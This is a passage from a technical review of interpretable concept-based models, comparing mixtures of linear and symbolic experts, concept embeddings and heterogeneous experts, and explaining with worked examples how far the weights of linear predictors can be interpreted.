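The pendulum results are the best argument for this approach. When the operations include sine, a formula of 6 symbols is as accurate as a network of 706. Without sine, the search has to build a polynomial, which is three times as long and still has more than four times the error. The word problems need only multiplication, so the larger set of operations doesn't help there.

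A predictor with low error can still produce long formulas. The team also tried Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection and then replace the curves with symbols. On the word problems, these networks had lower error than Sym-M-CBE (0.96 against 1.33), but their formulas averaged 891 symbols, compared with 25 for Sym-M-CBE.

#### Limits of the formulas

A correct formula can also magnify the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder misreads the 2 in 5 ÷ 2 as 0.1, division gives 50 instead of 2.5. On the digits, the four true formulas, supplied by hand, had a mean squared error of 782, compared with 23 for four linear experts, although the two had almost the same average error.

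Symbolic regression has less to offer when the concepts are yes-or-no. The square of 0 or 1 is the number itself, so only products of different concepts add anything to a weighted sum. For "squirrel", the search returned a plain weighted sum of nine concepts. For one albatross, the formula includes this term:

1.66 × grey × (−1.15 × grey − 0.40)

Since "grey" is either 0 or 1, this equals −2.57 × grey. Other parts of the formula multiply several brackets together, and few people could say what those parts mean. The search is also slow, particularly with many concepts or operations, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge.

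### Experts of different kinds

Sym-M-CBE's experts can already differ in form, since one may multiply and another add. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, combine three established kinds of classifier instead:

- a shallow decision tree, which asks about one feature at a time
- a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a straight border at any angle
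- quadratic discriminant analysis, which draws curved borders based on the average and spread of each class

They argue that a mixture of trees alone has to approximate a slanted border with a staircase, while a linear expert could draw the border directly. Their data are raw features, not predicted concepts.

The selector is the linear one of Jordan and Jacobs, and training follows expectation-maximisation. This requires every expert to give probabilities, so the team converts the support vector machine's scores into probabilities first. They also avoid the inner loop that the selector normally needs in each round. If X is the table of inputs and R is the table of responsibilities minus the selector's current probabilities, the selector's weights change by

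γ (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ R

This step is γB, where B is an ordinary least-squares fit to the selector's errors and γ is the step size. To first order, the step raises the selector's objective by γ‖XB‖², and curvature reduces that gain by at most half of γ²‖XB‖². The step therefore never lowers the objective when γ is between 0 and 2. This guarantee covers only the selector's step, so training as a whole can still end at a poor solution.

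Chatterjee and colleagues tested the mixture on eight artificial and eight real datasets, mostly with ten random splits into training and test data. The table gives the accuracies on the real data, using the better of two tree depths for both mixtures.

| Dataset | Random forest | Trees only | Mixed kinds | Share of tree / linear / quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 94% | 94% | 95% | 62 / 0 / 38 |
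| Breast cancer | 94% | 93% | 92% | 53 / 0 / 47 |
| Gym (choosing actions) | 94% | 94% | 94% | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Adult (income) | 79% | 85% | 85% | 8 / 90 / 2 |
| Wine | 99% | 93% | 94% | 50 / 0 / 50 |
| Votes in Congress | 96% | 94% | 95% | 48 / 2 / 50 |
| Sonar signals | 80% | 72% | 73% | 33 / 0 / 67 |
| Rice varieties | 92% | 92% | 93% | 42 / 24 / 34 |

Mixing kinds of predictor improves on trees alone by at most about a point, which is within the usual variation between splits. The random forest, a large ensemble of trees that is hard to interpret, is clearly better on the wine and sonar data.

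The mixture often collapsed to one expert. The tree handled all the Gym data, and the linear expert handled 90% of the Adult data. The quadratic expert handled all the data on three artificial datasets, and on a fourth it did so in one of the two settings. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that a collapse can be good, because it may mean that one simple model is enough. They don't yet have a test that distinguishes this from a training failure.

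Mixing kinds gained most over trees alone, by 3 to 5 points, on the three artificial datasets with a complete collapse. The benefit there came from using a better kind of model for the whole dataset, which a researcher could also find by fitting each kind separately. The reported accuracy in these cases is also somewhat inflated, because whenever one expert's share exceeded 90%, the team also trained that expert alone and reported the better of the two test results.

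In this competition, linear experts received at most 2% of the inputs on six of the eight real datasets. But a low share doesn't prove that a linear rule would have failed. On one artificial dataset, the best border was essentially straight, yet the quadratic expert received every input because it can represent straight borders too. On another, the true border consists of two straight lines, which two linear experts could have represented exactly, but the mixture used the linear expert for one line and the quadratic expert for the other.

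A quadratic expert is also much harder to read. With the 60 features of the sonar data, it needs 60 averages for each class and another 1,830 numbers to describe that class's spread, while a linear border takes 61 numbers in total. And since the model blends the experts' probabilities, a reader may have to consider several experts to understand one answer.

### Concept embeddings

Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give up a readable task predictor to gain accuracy. They still predict named concepts, but they also use the input to compute a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each concept. In the version that De Santis and colleagues tested, each embedding has 16 numbers, so 112 bird concepts become 1,792 numbers. A small neural network turns these into the answer.

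The gain can be large. With all 112 concepts, the CEM classified 81.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 81.7% for the black box. It also matched the black box on the animals, CIFAR-10 and the word problems. On the pendulum, however, its average error was 0.60, compared with 0.14 for the black box.

The hidden-sign example shows where the extra accuracy can come from. For numerical concepts, the model multiplies the embedding by the predicted value, so that a correction still has an effect. Suppose the embedding of the second digit, b, contains a number that is 1 when the picture has a plus sign and −1 when it has a minus sign. After the multiplication, the network receives b or −b and only has to add the first digit, a. If the encoder misreads b, a person can correct it and get the right answer for either sign.

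But the value labelled "second digit" now also contains the sign, which isn't one of the concepts. A person can see and correct the digit, but can't directly see the sign or how the network combines the two. When the input is noisy, the embeddings can also contain errors that correcting the concepts doesn't fix.

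## What a reader can learn from an expert's weights

An expert's weight for a concept is the exact amount by which the expert's score changes when that concept increases by one while the other concepts and the choice of expert stay the same. If the expert computes wₘ · c + βₘ, raising concept i by one adds that concept's weight to the score, whatever values the other concepts have. Readers misinterpret a weight when they forget one of the two conditions, or when they treat a fact about the formula as a fact about birds or animals.

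In Lin-M-CBE, correcting a concept never changes which expert is used, but using a different picture can. A photograph of a bird with a different bill may go to another expert, whose weights for all the other concepts also differ.

In real inputs, one concept often can't change while the others stay the same. De Santis and colleagues print an expert's equation for the Laysan albatross in which a dagger-shaped bill has a weight of 5.33 and a hooked bill has a weight of −1.62. Replacing a hooked bill with a dagger-shaped one changes both concepts, so it raises the score by 6.95. If every bird had exactly one of the listed bill shapes, adding 10 to every bill-shape weight and subtracting 10 from the constant would leave all scores unchanged. The hooked bill's weight would then be 8.38 instead of −1.62, so a reader could not interpret its sign on its own.

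When the answer is a class, the model turns the scores into probabilities, and the effect of a weight on a probability depends on the starting value. Suppose a concept adds 2 to one species' score and nothing to the others. If that species' probability was 50%, it rises to 88%, and if it was 95%, it rises to 99.3%. The odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, whatever the starting probability.

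### Units, shared weight and noise

The size of a weight depends on the unit of its concept. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) uses a linear model of apartment prices that adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The first weight is 350 times the second, but 700 extra square feet raise the predicted price as much as two extra bathrooms. If area were measured in thousands of square feet, it would have the larger weight, but the predictions would not change.

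Weights are fairer to compare after multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its concept. This helps even for yes-or-no concepts, which share a scale. A concept present in half of the pictures has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one present in 1 of 200 pictures has a standard deviation of 0.07. If both have the same weight, the common concept accounts for far more of the variation in the scores.

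The training data also may not determine the separate weights of concepts that occur together. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, list high correlations between inputs among the reasons why the weights of linear classifiers are hard to interpret. Suppose that "grey wings" and "grey back" always appear together in the training data. Weights of 4 and 0, of 2 and 2, or of 7 and −3 then all add 4 to the score of a bird with both and nothing to the score of any other bird, so all three pairs fit the data equally well.

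The choice between the pairs depends instead on the penalty on the weights. An L1 penalty rules out 7 and −3 but is equal for the other two pairs, whose absolute values both total 4. A squared penalty is lowest for 2 and 2. The choice makes no difference until someone intervenes. A person who corrects only "grey wings" from 0 to 1 adds 4 to the score with one pair of weights and 2 with another. Such ties are more likely in the bird data after the majority vote, because two concepts then only have to match across 200 species instead of thousands of photographs.

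The apartment study includes a weight that is hard to interpret because its feature is correlated with others. A version of the model with eight features gives the total number of rooms a negative weight. The model already counts bedrooms, bathrooms and area separately, so this weight is the change in predicted price when an apartment has one more room of some other kind but the same floor area. It doesn't mean that larger apartments are cheaper. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this weight confused some participants.

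A concept that has nothing to do with the answer can even get the largest weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, demonstrate this with brain signals, but the arithmetic is the same for concepts. Let s be the signal that determines the answer and d a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and suppose the two measurements are

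x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

If two measurements are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance, then x₁ − x₂ = s, so the best weights for recovering the signal are 1 and −1. The second measurement contains no signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first's because subtracting it removes the disturbance.

Something similar could happen with birds. A bird's bill and head both look larger in a photograph when the bird is close to the camera. If two species differ only in the length of their bills, a classifier can use the apparent size of the head to correct for distance. Head size then gets a large negative weight for the long-billed species, and a reader could wrongly conclude that this species has a small head.

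In another example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes have average values of 1.5 and −1.5 on x₁ and the same average, 0, on x₂. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. The best linear weights are proportional to the inverse of this covariance matrix times the difference between the averages:

Σ⁻¹ (3, 0) ∝ (1, 2)

The irrelevant measurement, x₂, gets twice the weight of the relevant one, x₁. In the simulated data, the correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

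Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights w into a pattern, which describes how strongly each input varies along with the score:

a = Σₓ w / variance of the score

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data, including the difference between the classes. If the classes are equally common, the variance of x₁ is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so for w = (1, 2)

Σₓ w = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

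The variance of the score is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly assigns zero to x₂. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this conversion to find out which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

A reader still needs the weight to predict what will happen after correcting a concept, but can use the pattern to see which concepts go along with an answer. For a mixture, the reader would have to compute a separate pattern for each expert from the inputs that the selector sends to it, because concepts that are correlated in one expert's inputs may not be correlated in another's.

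A task predictor trained on the encoder's output can also use one concept to correct for the encoder's mistakes in another. Its weights then partly reflect those mistakes. Lin-M-CBE avoids this by training its experts on the true concept values.

### Weights near zero

A weight of zero means that the formula ignores a concept, but the concept may still matter, like the second digit in the hidden-sign example. Two of the equations that De Santis and colleagues learned with a single expert show how hard this is to notice:

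pendulum: 2.3583θ − 0.0042φ + 10.0064

shape: −2.5430h − 0.0001v + 2.9265

In the pendulum task, φ is the angle of the light, which doesn't affect the ball's position, so φ's tiny weight is correct. In the shape task, h and v are the horizontal and vertical position of a shape, and the true rule is exp(sin(2πh) + cos(2πv)). Moving the shape from the edge (v = 0) to the middle (v = 0.5) divides the answer by e², or about 7.4. Moving it on to the opposite edge multiplies the answer by the same amount, so the best straight line in v is flat. A reader can't tell from the equations alone that φ is irrelevant and v is important.

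Using several experts doesn't always help. For the arithmetic word problems, the paper prints these four, here rounded and sorted by their first weight:

−4.33N₀ + 0.07N₁ − 0.08N₂ − 0.23

−0.92N₀ + 0.11N₁ + 0.18N₂ − 0.14

1.21N₀ − 0.01N₁ + 0.05N₂ − 0.04

4.51N₀ − 0.12N₁ − 0.06N₂ + 0.25

All four true rules use all three numbers, as in N₀ × (N₁ + N₂), but anyone reading this list would conclude that only the first number in the text matters much.

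The four experts look more like multipliers of different sizes than like different rules. For example, if N₀, N₁ and N₂ are 2, 3 and 1, the rule N₀ × (N₁ + N₂) gives 8, and the last expert gives 8.9. On this reading, which isn't in the paper, N₁ and N₂ affect the answer mainly by influencing which expert the selector picks, and that influence doesn't appear in any weight.

### Squirrels and rabbits

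With classes, a single weight has no meaning by itself. The model computes the probability of class k from the scores of all classes with the softmax function:

p(k) = exp(wₖ · c + βₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · c + βⱼ)

Adding the same list of numbers u to the weights of every class multiplies the softmax's numerator and every term of its denominator by exp(u · c), which cancels. Infinitely many tables of weights therefore give identical predictions, and only the differences between the classes' weights are the same in all of them.

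De Santis and colleagues print the equations for "squirrel" and "rabbit" from the animal task with nine concepts. The next table adds the difference between the two equations. Its last column gives the formula for "squirrel" from Sym-M-CBE, which also turned out to be a plain weighted sum.

| Concept | Squirrel | Rabbit | Rabbit minus squirrel | Squirrel in Sym-M-CBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | −8.37 | 3.59 | 11.97 | −2.33 |
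| grey | 4.45 | 0.40 | −4.05 | 1.87 |
| stripes | −1.21 | −2.10 | −0.89 | −1.98 |
| hairless | −5.63 | −1.64 | 4.00 | −2.48 |
| flippers | −1.70 | −1.65 | 0.05 | −1.72 |
| paws | 1.88 | 6.42 | 4.54 | 1.33 |
| plains | −3.83 | 2.54 | 6.37 | −2.28 |
| fierce | −4.67 | −6.10 | −1.43 | −2.05 |
| solitary | 2.33 | −8.13 | −10.45 | 1.39 |
| constant | 0.46 | −3.53 | −3.99 | 0.52 |

The signs of the weights look sensible at first. An animal that is grey, has paws and lives alone is probably a squirrel, and one that has paws, lives on plains and doesn't live alone is probably a rabbit. A fierce animal is less likely to be either.

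The differences are harder to explain. "Hairless" has a negative weight for both animals, but a less negative one for the rabbit. Changing "hairless" from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the odds of rabbit over squirrel by e⁴, or about 55. Neither animal is hairless, so this is a side effect of separating both from other species.

The weight for "black" is −8.4 for "squirrel" and 3.6 for "rabbit". Adding the same number to the "black" weight of all 50 classes doesn't change the predictions. Adding 8.4 makes these two weights 0 and 12, and subtracting 3.6 makes them −12 and 0. Being black therefore counts in favour of "rabbit" only relative to another class, here by 12 over "squirrel".

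Even this is true only if both equations belong to the same expert, which the paper doesn't specify. Each expert can have its own arbitrary shift u, so comparing a weight in one expert with a weight in another can be meaningless. Readers have to compare classes within each expert first. An L1 penalty reduces the problem. It is smallest when each concept's median weight across the classes is zero, and a weight is then a comparison with a typical class. But the penalty in Lin-M-CBE is very weak, so training may stop before the medians reach zero.

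It's also doubtful that the difference of 12 is a fact about squirrels and rabbits. The attributes in this dataset describe species, not individual photographs, so the experts train on only one set of concept values for squirrels, and the weight can't reflect how many of the photographed squirrels are black. The signs probably just show which attributes the dataset assigns to each species.

The size of the weight also depends on the other classes. Suppose another species has the same attributes as the squirrel except that it is black. The classifier then has to separate the two by colour alone, which takes a large difference in their weights for "black". If the model were retrained without that species, the squirrel's weight for "black" could shrink, although nothing about squirrels would have changed.

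The last column of the table is further evidence that the sizes of the weights mean little. All nine signs match those of the linear expert, as do the signs for "deer", the third animal in the paper. But the largest squirrel weight in the linear expert is seven times the smallest and belongs to "black", while the largest in the symbolic formula is less than twice the smallest and belongs to "hairless". Someone ranking the concepts by importance would therefore get different lists from two kinds of model whose accuracies, with two to five experts, differ by less than one percentage point.

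Surprising signs can still help a reader find errors. The albatross equation favours a dagger-shaped bill over a hooked one, but real albatrosses have hooked bills. The symbolic formula for the species has the same two signs, so bad luck in training probably isn't the cause. Perhaps the labels are wrong, or the concept names are attached to the wrong columns. A reader can't tell which from the equation but would know what to check, whereas a black box would not have revealed the problem.

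### Four experts and four operations

De Santis and colleagues don't say which of their four digit experts stands for which operation, so any match between them is an interpretation of the weights. Putting in digits tests it:

| Expert | Digits | Expert's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77a + 3.73b − 1.04 | 7 and 8 | 55.2 | 56 for multiplication |
| 2.65a + 2.65b − 1.35 | 5 and 5 | 25.2 | 25 for multiplication |
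| 1.08a + 1.01b − 0.22 | 6 and 3 | 9.3 | 9 for addition |
| 0.69a − 0.58b + 0.31 | 8 and 2 | 4.7 | 6 for subtraction, 4 for division |

The interpretation fits these digits well, but it fits others less well. For 9 × 9, the first expert gives 66.5 instead of 81. Still, the two multiplication experts seem to divide the products by size, with one for large products and the other for medium ones.

An expert's result can be nearly right even when its weights are wrong. For 7 × 8, the first expert is off by less than 1. But when the first factor, a, rises from 7 to 8, the true product rises by 8 and the expert's result rises by only 3.8. If the encoder has misread the 7 as a 6, correcting it raises the expert's result by less than half as much as it should.

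The reason is probably the penalty on the constants. The plane tangent to the product at 7 and 8 has weights of 8 and 7 and a constant of −56. When training keeps the constant near zero, the expert needs much smaller weights to output 56. The weight of 3.77 therefore depends on a training setting, so it is not a reliable measure of the first digit's effect on the product.

### The number of weights to read

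A reader can learn from the weights only if there are few enough to read. Knab and colleagues similarly say that the concepts should be sufficient for the task but few enough for people to inspect. On the bird data with 112 concepts, the model with one expert keeps an average of 22,353 of its 22,400 weights over five runs. Reading them once, at five seconds per weight, would take 31 hours. With two experts, the average is about 27,000 weights, which would take 37 hours.

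Smaller concept sets make inspection realistic. With the nine animal concepts, two experts together have about 600 weights, which would take 50 minutes to read at the same speed. But the softmax function requires the reader to compare classes, which is more work than reading each weight once. Two bird species differ in up to 112 weights per expert, and 200 species form 19,900 pairs. A reader can feasibly explain why the model scored one species above another in a particular photograph, but not check every such comparison in advance.

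De Santis and colleagues compared LICEM's continuous spread of weights for "brown underparts" with a mixture's two fixed weights, but they plotted only the crested auklet's weights. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for a concept doesn't change the predictions. LICEM could add a different amount for each picture, so some of its spread may have no effect. The mixture's two weights could also differ only by such a shift, in which case brown underparts would affect both experts' predictions in the same way. Plotting the difference between the auklet's weight and that of a similar species would avoid both problems.

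### How people use visible weights

Experiments on whether seeing a linear model's weights helps people have had mixed results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and model predictions, but only some saw the weights. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

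People who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions, while those who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The team hadn't planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

Seeing the weights didn't make people use the model better. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the simple model with its weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without weights, even though in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). Most would have done better to follow the model, since their own estimates were less accurate on average.

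The most worrying result is that people who saw the model's weights corrected a badly wrong price less than people who didn't. The team invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. Anyone who could see that weight had all the information needed to spot the problem.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the mistake |
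|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | harmful |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before they saw the model | no significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and half saw a warning about unusual apartments | harmful without the warning, no significant effect with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The last two experiments support this, since the harm disappeared when people had already looked at the apartment by themselves or when a message pointed out its odd combination of rooms. The team suggests warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone wants them.

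But the weights did help the researchers design the unusual apartments. By reading them, the researchers noticed that the model overvalues bathrooms when nothing else changes, which would have been harder to discover in a black box. Reading weights may therefore be more useful to someone who examines a model before it is used than to someone who makes repeated decisions with it. This favours a fixed list of experts over weights that change with every input.

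The experiments used one model, one task and participants without special training, so an ornithologist reading bird concepts might do better. But eight weights were too many for these participants, and a linear expert that classifies birds has 112 for each species.

There is less evidence about mixtures. De Santis and colleagues varied the permitted operations for different users, but those users were simulated. They measured readability by counting the symbols in the formulas, assuming that shorter formulas are easier to understand. Ismail and colleagues included linear experts in their user study, but the task resembled guessing a model's prediction, the only task in which visible weights also helped in the apartment study. They didn't ask anyone to find a mistake or judge a whole set of experts, and their features were measurements rather than predicted concepts.

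## Where linear experts lose accuracy

Linear experts can be less accurate than a black box because the answer may depend on the concepts in a way that no weighted sum can express, or because the predicted concepts may lack information that the black box gets directly from the input. A more flexible predictor over the same concepts can help only with the first problem. De Santis and colleagues tested several kinds of predictor, which lets us roughly separate the two losses. On their classification tasks, a single linear function does almost as well as a small network over the same concepts, and most of the gap to the black box remains even with the network. On their numerical tasks, the linear form matters much more.

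### The tasks and the black box

Five of the nine tasks are classification. AWA2, a dataset of animal pictures, covers 50 species and comes with 85 concepts, or nine in a reduced version. CUB, a dataset of bird pictures, comes with 112 concepts, or 22 in a reduced version. CIFAR-10 has no human concept labels, so 143 concepts were generated for it with the label-free CBM's method.

The paper lists breast colour and bill length among the attributes in the reduced bird set, but its printed equations use upperparts colour and tail shape instead. This mismatch makes it more likely that mislabelled columns caused the odd weights for the Laysan albatross.

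The other four tasks have numerical answers. The word problems come from MAWPS, a collection of about 3,300 arithmetic problems in English. The team kept those that follow the four most common formulas and created more training examples by replacing the numbers. The pendulum pictures combine 100 pendulum angles with 1,000 lamp angles. One of the remaining tasks uses two handwritten digits with a sign between them, and the other uses the function of a shape's position.

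All the models, including the black box, use stored features from large pretrained networks that De Santis and colleagues didn't retrain. The black box is a small network with one hidden layer that maps these features to the answer. Models with concept embeddings had lower errors than the black box on three of the four numerical tasks, although the paper calls the black box an upper bound on accuracy. On the digits, LICEM's average error was 1.55, compared with 2.12 for the black box.

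On the birds, the black box is 81.7% accurate, while the distilled CBM of Tapli and colleagues, which has a linear task predictor, reached 86.73% with an image network fine-tuned on birds. So the black box isn't an upper bound here either, and a stronger one could make the gaps below larger.

### Classification

The next table gives average accuracies over five runs. The small network has one hidden layer and receives the same predicted concepts as the linear expert.

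| Task | One linear expert | Best linear mixture | One small network over the concepts | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 concepts | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 74.2% | 97.3% | 74.5% | 97.6% |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 68.6% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 81.7% |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 54.6% | 69.1% | 56.1% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | 81.5% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 87.6% |

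The small network splits the gap between one linear expert and the black box into two parts, here in percentage points:

| Task | Whole gap | Recovered by the small network | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 concepts | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 23.4 | 0.3 | 23.1 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 13.1 | 1.8 | 11.3 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 26.7 | 1.5 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | 6.1 | 0.3 | 5.8 |

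De Santis and colleagues claim that choosing the right number and kind of experts allows "matching black-box accuracy without compromising interpretability". This is true for the animals, where the best linear mixture is at most 0.3 points below black-box accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it is about 2 points below. The claim is false for the birds, where the best linear mixtures are 11 and 12 points below, and the best symbolic ones (69.7% with all the concepts and 70.9% with 22) also fall short.

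#### Why one weighted sum can be enough

A linear expert can do something quite powerful with yes-or-no concepts, which is to find the species whose description is closest to the predicted one. Let c be the list of predicted concepts and k the description of a species, both made of zeros and ones. The number of concepts on which they differ is

Σ cᵢ + Σ kᵢ − 2 Σ cᵢ kᵢ

The term Σ cᵢ is the same for every species, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted sum, so a linear expert can give each species a weight of 2 for every concept in its description, 0 for every other concept, and a constant equal to minus the number of concepts in the description. The closest species then gets the highest score.

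One linear expert can identify every species if each species has a different description and the encoder makes no mistakes. With all 112 concepts, every bird species has its own description, so the 13-point gap must be at least partly due to the encoder's mistakes. The encoder of Lin-M-CBE is 95.2% accurate on the birds, which means about 5 wrong concepts per picture. On the animals, which have 85 concepts, it gets only 0.4 concepts per picture wrong, and there is no gap. On CIFAR-10 it gets about 30 concepts per picture wrong, but the loss of accuracy is smaller than on the birds because there are only 10 classes to distinguish.

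With nine animal concepts, some of the 50 species probably share a description, and no function of the concepts can distinguish species that do. Four very different kinds of single predictor have almost the same accuracy on this task: 74.1% for logical rules, 74.2% for weighted sums, 74.4% for formulas found by search and 74.5% for small networks. The linear model's published size also matches weighted sums for only about 39 species, as would be the case if it never predicted the other 11. Adding experts helps here because the selector takes the picture as input.

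#### What the small network can't measure

The small network is an imperfect test of how much a non-linear predictor could gain. Like the linear experts, it trained on true concepts, and a linear expert can already classify the true bird concepts perfectly. This training could not expose the network to the encoder's systematic errors, such as confusing two similar wing patterns whenever a bird is in shade. A network trained on the encoder's output could learn to correct these errors and might gain more.

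Non-linear experts also gain more in a mixture. The table compares the best results with up to five experts:

| Task | Linear experts | Small networks as experts |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 concepts | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 69.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | 85.7% | 85.8% |

With 112 bird concepts, replacing the single linear expert with a network adds 1.8 points and adding more linear experts adds 1.9, but doing both adds 6.9. The split based on single predictors therefore understates how much accuracy linear experts lose on the birds. The paper doesn't explain why the combination helps so much more.

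De Santis and colleagues conclude that networks over concepts are rarely worth their size, because simpler experts are often as accurate. On the bird data, however, several network mixtures are among the best trade-offs between accuracy and size on all six of the paper's measures of size, though they aren't readable. The most accurate of these for 112 concepts has about 9.9 million symbols, compared with 89,000 for the best linear mixture.

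#### A gap between two linear predictors

The results of Tapli and colleagues support the view that the concepts matter more than the form of the predictor in picture classification. Their black box and their CBM both end in a linear layer, so the linear form can't explain the difference in accuracy between them. On ImageNet100, with four image networks, the CBM was 3.0 to 5.7 points less accurate than the black box when the target concept scores came from SAIL. The gap was only 0.4 to 1.2 points when the scores came from the best vision-language model for each image network, though some of that improvement could be leakage.

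### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, an expert has to get the value right, not just rank the correct answer first. The table shows average errors. The symbolic column gives the best result with one to five experts. The team supplied the true formulas by hand.

| Task | One linear expert | Five linear experts | Best symbolic mixture | True formulas | One small network | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
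| Word problems | 5.43 | 2.49 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 4.97 | 0.79 |
| Pendulum | 3.04 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 2.45 | 0.14 |
| Digits | 8.54 | 2.52 | 2.85 | 2.67 | 8.65 | 2.12 |
| Shape position | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.93 |

#### The pendulum

The pendulum shows most clearly how much accuracy a straight line loses, because its angle completely determines the answer. Even the true formula has an error of 0.24, mostly because the encoder's estimate of the angle is slightly off. Of the 2.90 gap in error between one linear expert and the black box, 2.80 therefore comes from using a straight line instead of a sine, and 0.10 from everything else.

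Five linear experts close about 80% of the gap by replacing the curve with straight pieces. With a perfect encoder, dividing the range of angles into five equal pieces and fitting the best line to each would give an average error of about 0.3. Misread angles should add at most about 0.24. The measured error is 0.72, so the experts' lines or the selector's choices must be worse than they need to be. Drawing the expert at random probably contributes, and the penalty on the constants might too, since a line through the falling part of a sine curve needs a large constant.

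The small network is a poor basis for comparison here because it was too small to represent the curve. Its error is 2.45, even though it receives the angle and a formula with a single sine has an error of 0.24. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer takes 11 symbols per hidden unit plus 2 more, and the published average for this one is 37 symbols, so it had about three hidden units. In another experiment in the same paper, a network with 64 hidden units (706 symbols) had an error of 0.46. The networks in the classification tasks had about as many hidden units as there were concepts (112 for the birds), so their size is less of a concern.

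#### The word problems

In the word problems, a single function does badly whatever its form. One weighted sum has an error of 5.43, one formula found by search 5.12 and one small network 4.97. The reason is that the four rules give different answers for the same three numbers. If the numbers N₀, N₁ and N₂ are 2, 3 and 1, the possible answers are

N₀ × (N₁ − N₂) = 4

N₀ × (N₁ + N₂) = 8

N₂ × (N₀ + N₁) = 5

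N₂ × (N₀ − N₁) = −1

If the rules are equally common, the single function with the lowest squared error is their average, which simplifies to N₀ × (N₁ + N₂) / 2. In this example it gives 4, which misses the correct answer by 2.5 on average. Because the formula contains products, a linear function can only approximate it, but a closer approximation doesn't help much.

Non-linearity becomes valuable once a selector can choose between rules. With four experts, the error is 2.64 for linear experts, 1.40 for symbolic ones and 1.00 for the true formulas. Results from larger networks confirm that the form of the experts is what matters at this point. Four networks with about four hidden units each have an error of 2.16, while a mixture with 3,592 symbols, corresponding to four networks of 64 units, has an error of 1.05. The linear form therefore adds about 1.6 to the error, although comparing only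 single functions would have suggested an increase of less than 0.5.

#### When the right formula doesn't help

On the digits, five linear experts have a slightly lower average error than the four true formulas (2.52 against 2.67). The true formulas include multiplication and division, which magnify the encoder's mistakes. On the shape positions, five linear experts are close to the true formula (0.94 against 0.90), and both are about as accurate as the black box.

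A gain in accuracy from a curved formula therefore requires precise concepts, whether the encoder predicts them well or a person corrects them.

### Where the accuracy on the birds comes from

The comparisons so far attribute every correct answer to the concepts. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined whether this could be wrong, either because a model's prediction can bypass the concept scores or because the scores can reflect the species as a whole instead of the features they name.

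#### The labels

Saralajew and colleagues compared the usual majority-vote labels with the original labels for each picture. The two sets agree in only about 82% of cases, and in 84% of those where the annotators were certain.

In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the annotator saw a concept that the vote had removed, sometimes because only a minority of the species' pictures show that plumage. In the rest, the species normally has the feature but the annotator didn't mark it, often because the legs or the tail were hidden. The original labels contain mistakes too, since only one person annotated each picture.

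An encoder that reported only what is visible would agree with the majority-vote labels about 82% of the time. Lin-M-CBE's encoder agrees with them 95.2% of the time, so it must infer some concepts from others or from the general look of the species. A model that recognises the species can get all of these labels right without looking for the individual features.

#### What the concepts alone can support

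Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor on the original labels for each picture, without the images. The best, a network with two hidden layers, identified the species in 37.5% of the test pictures. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and concept embedding models (CEMs) commonly exceed 70%.

The team treats 37.5% as a reference point, not a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and yes-or-no labels omit details that an encoder's score can capture, such as how curved a bill is. But the difference is large enough to raise the question of what else the models use.

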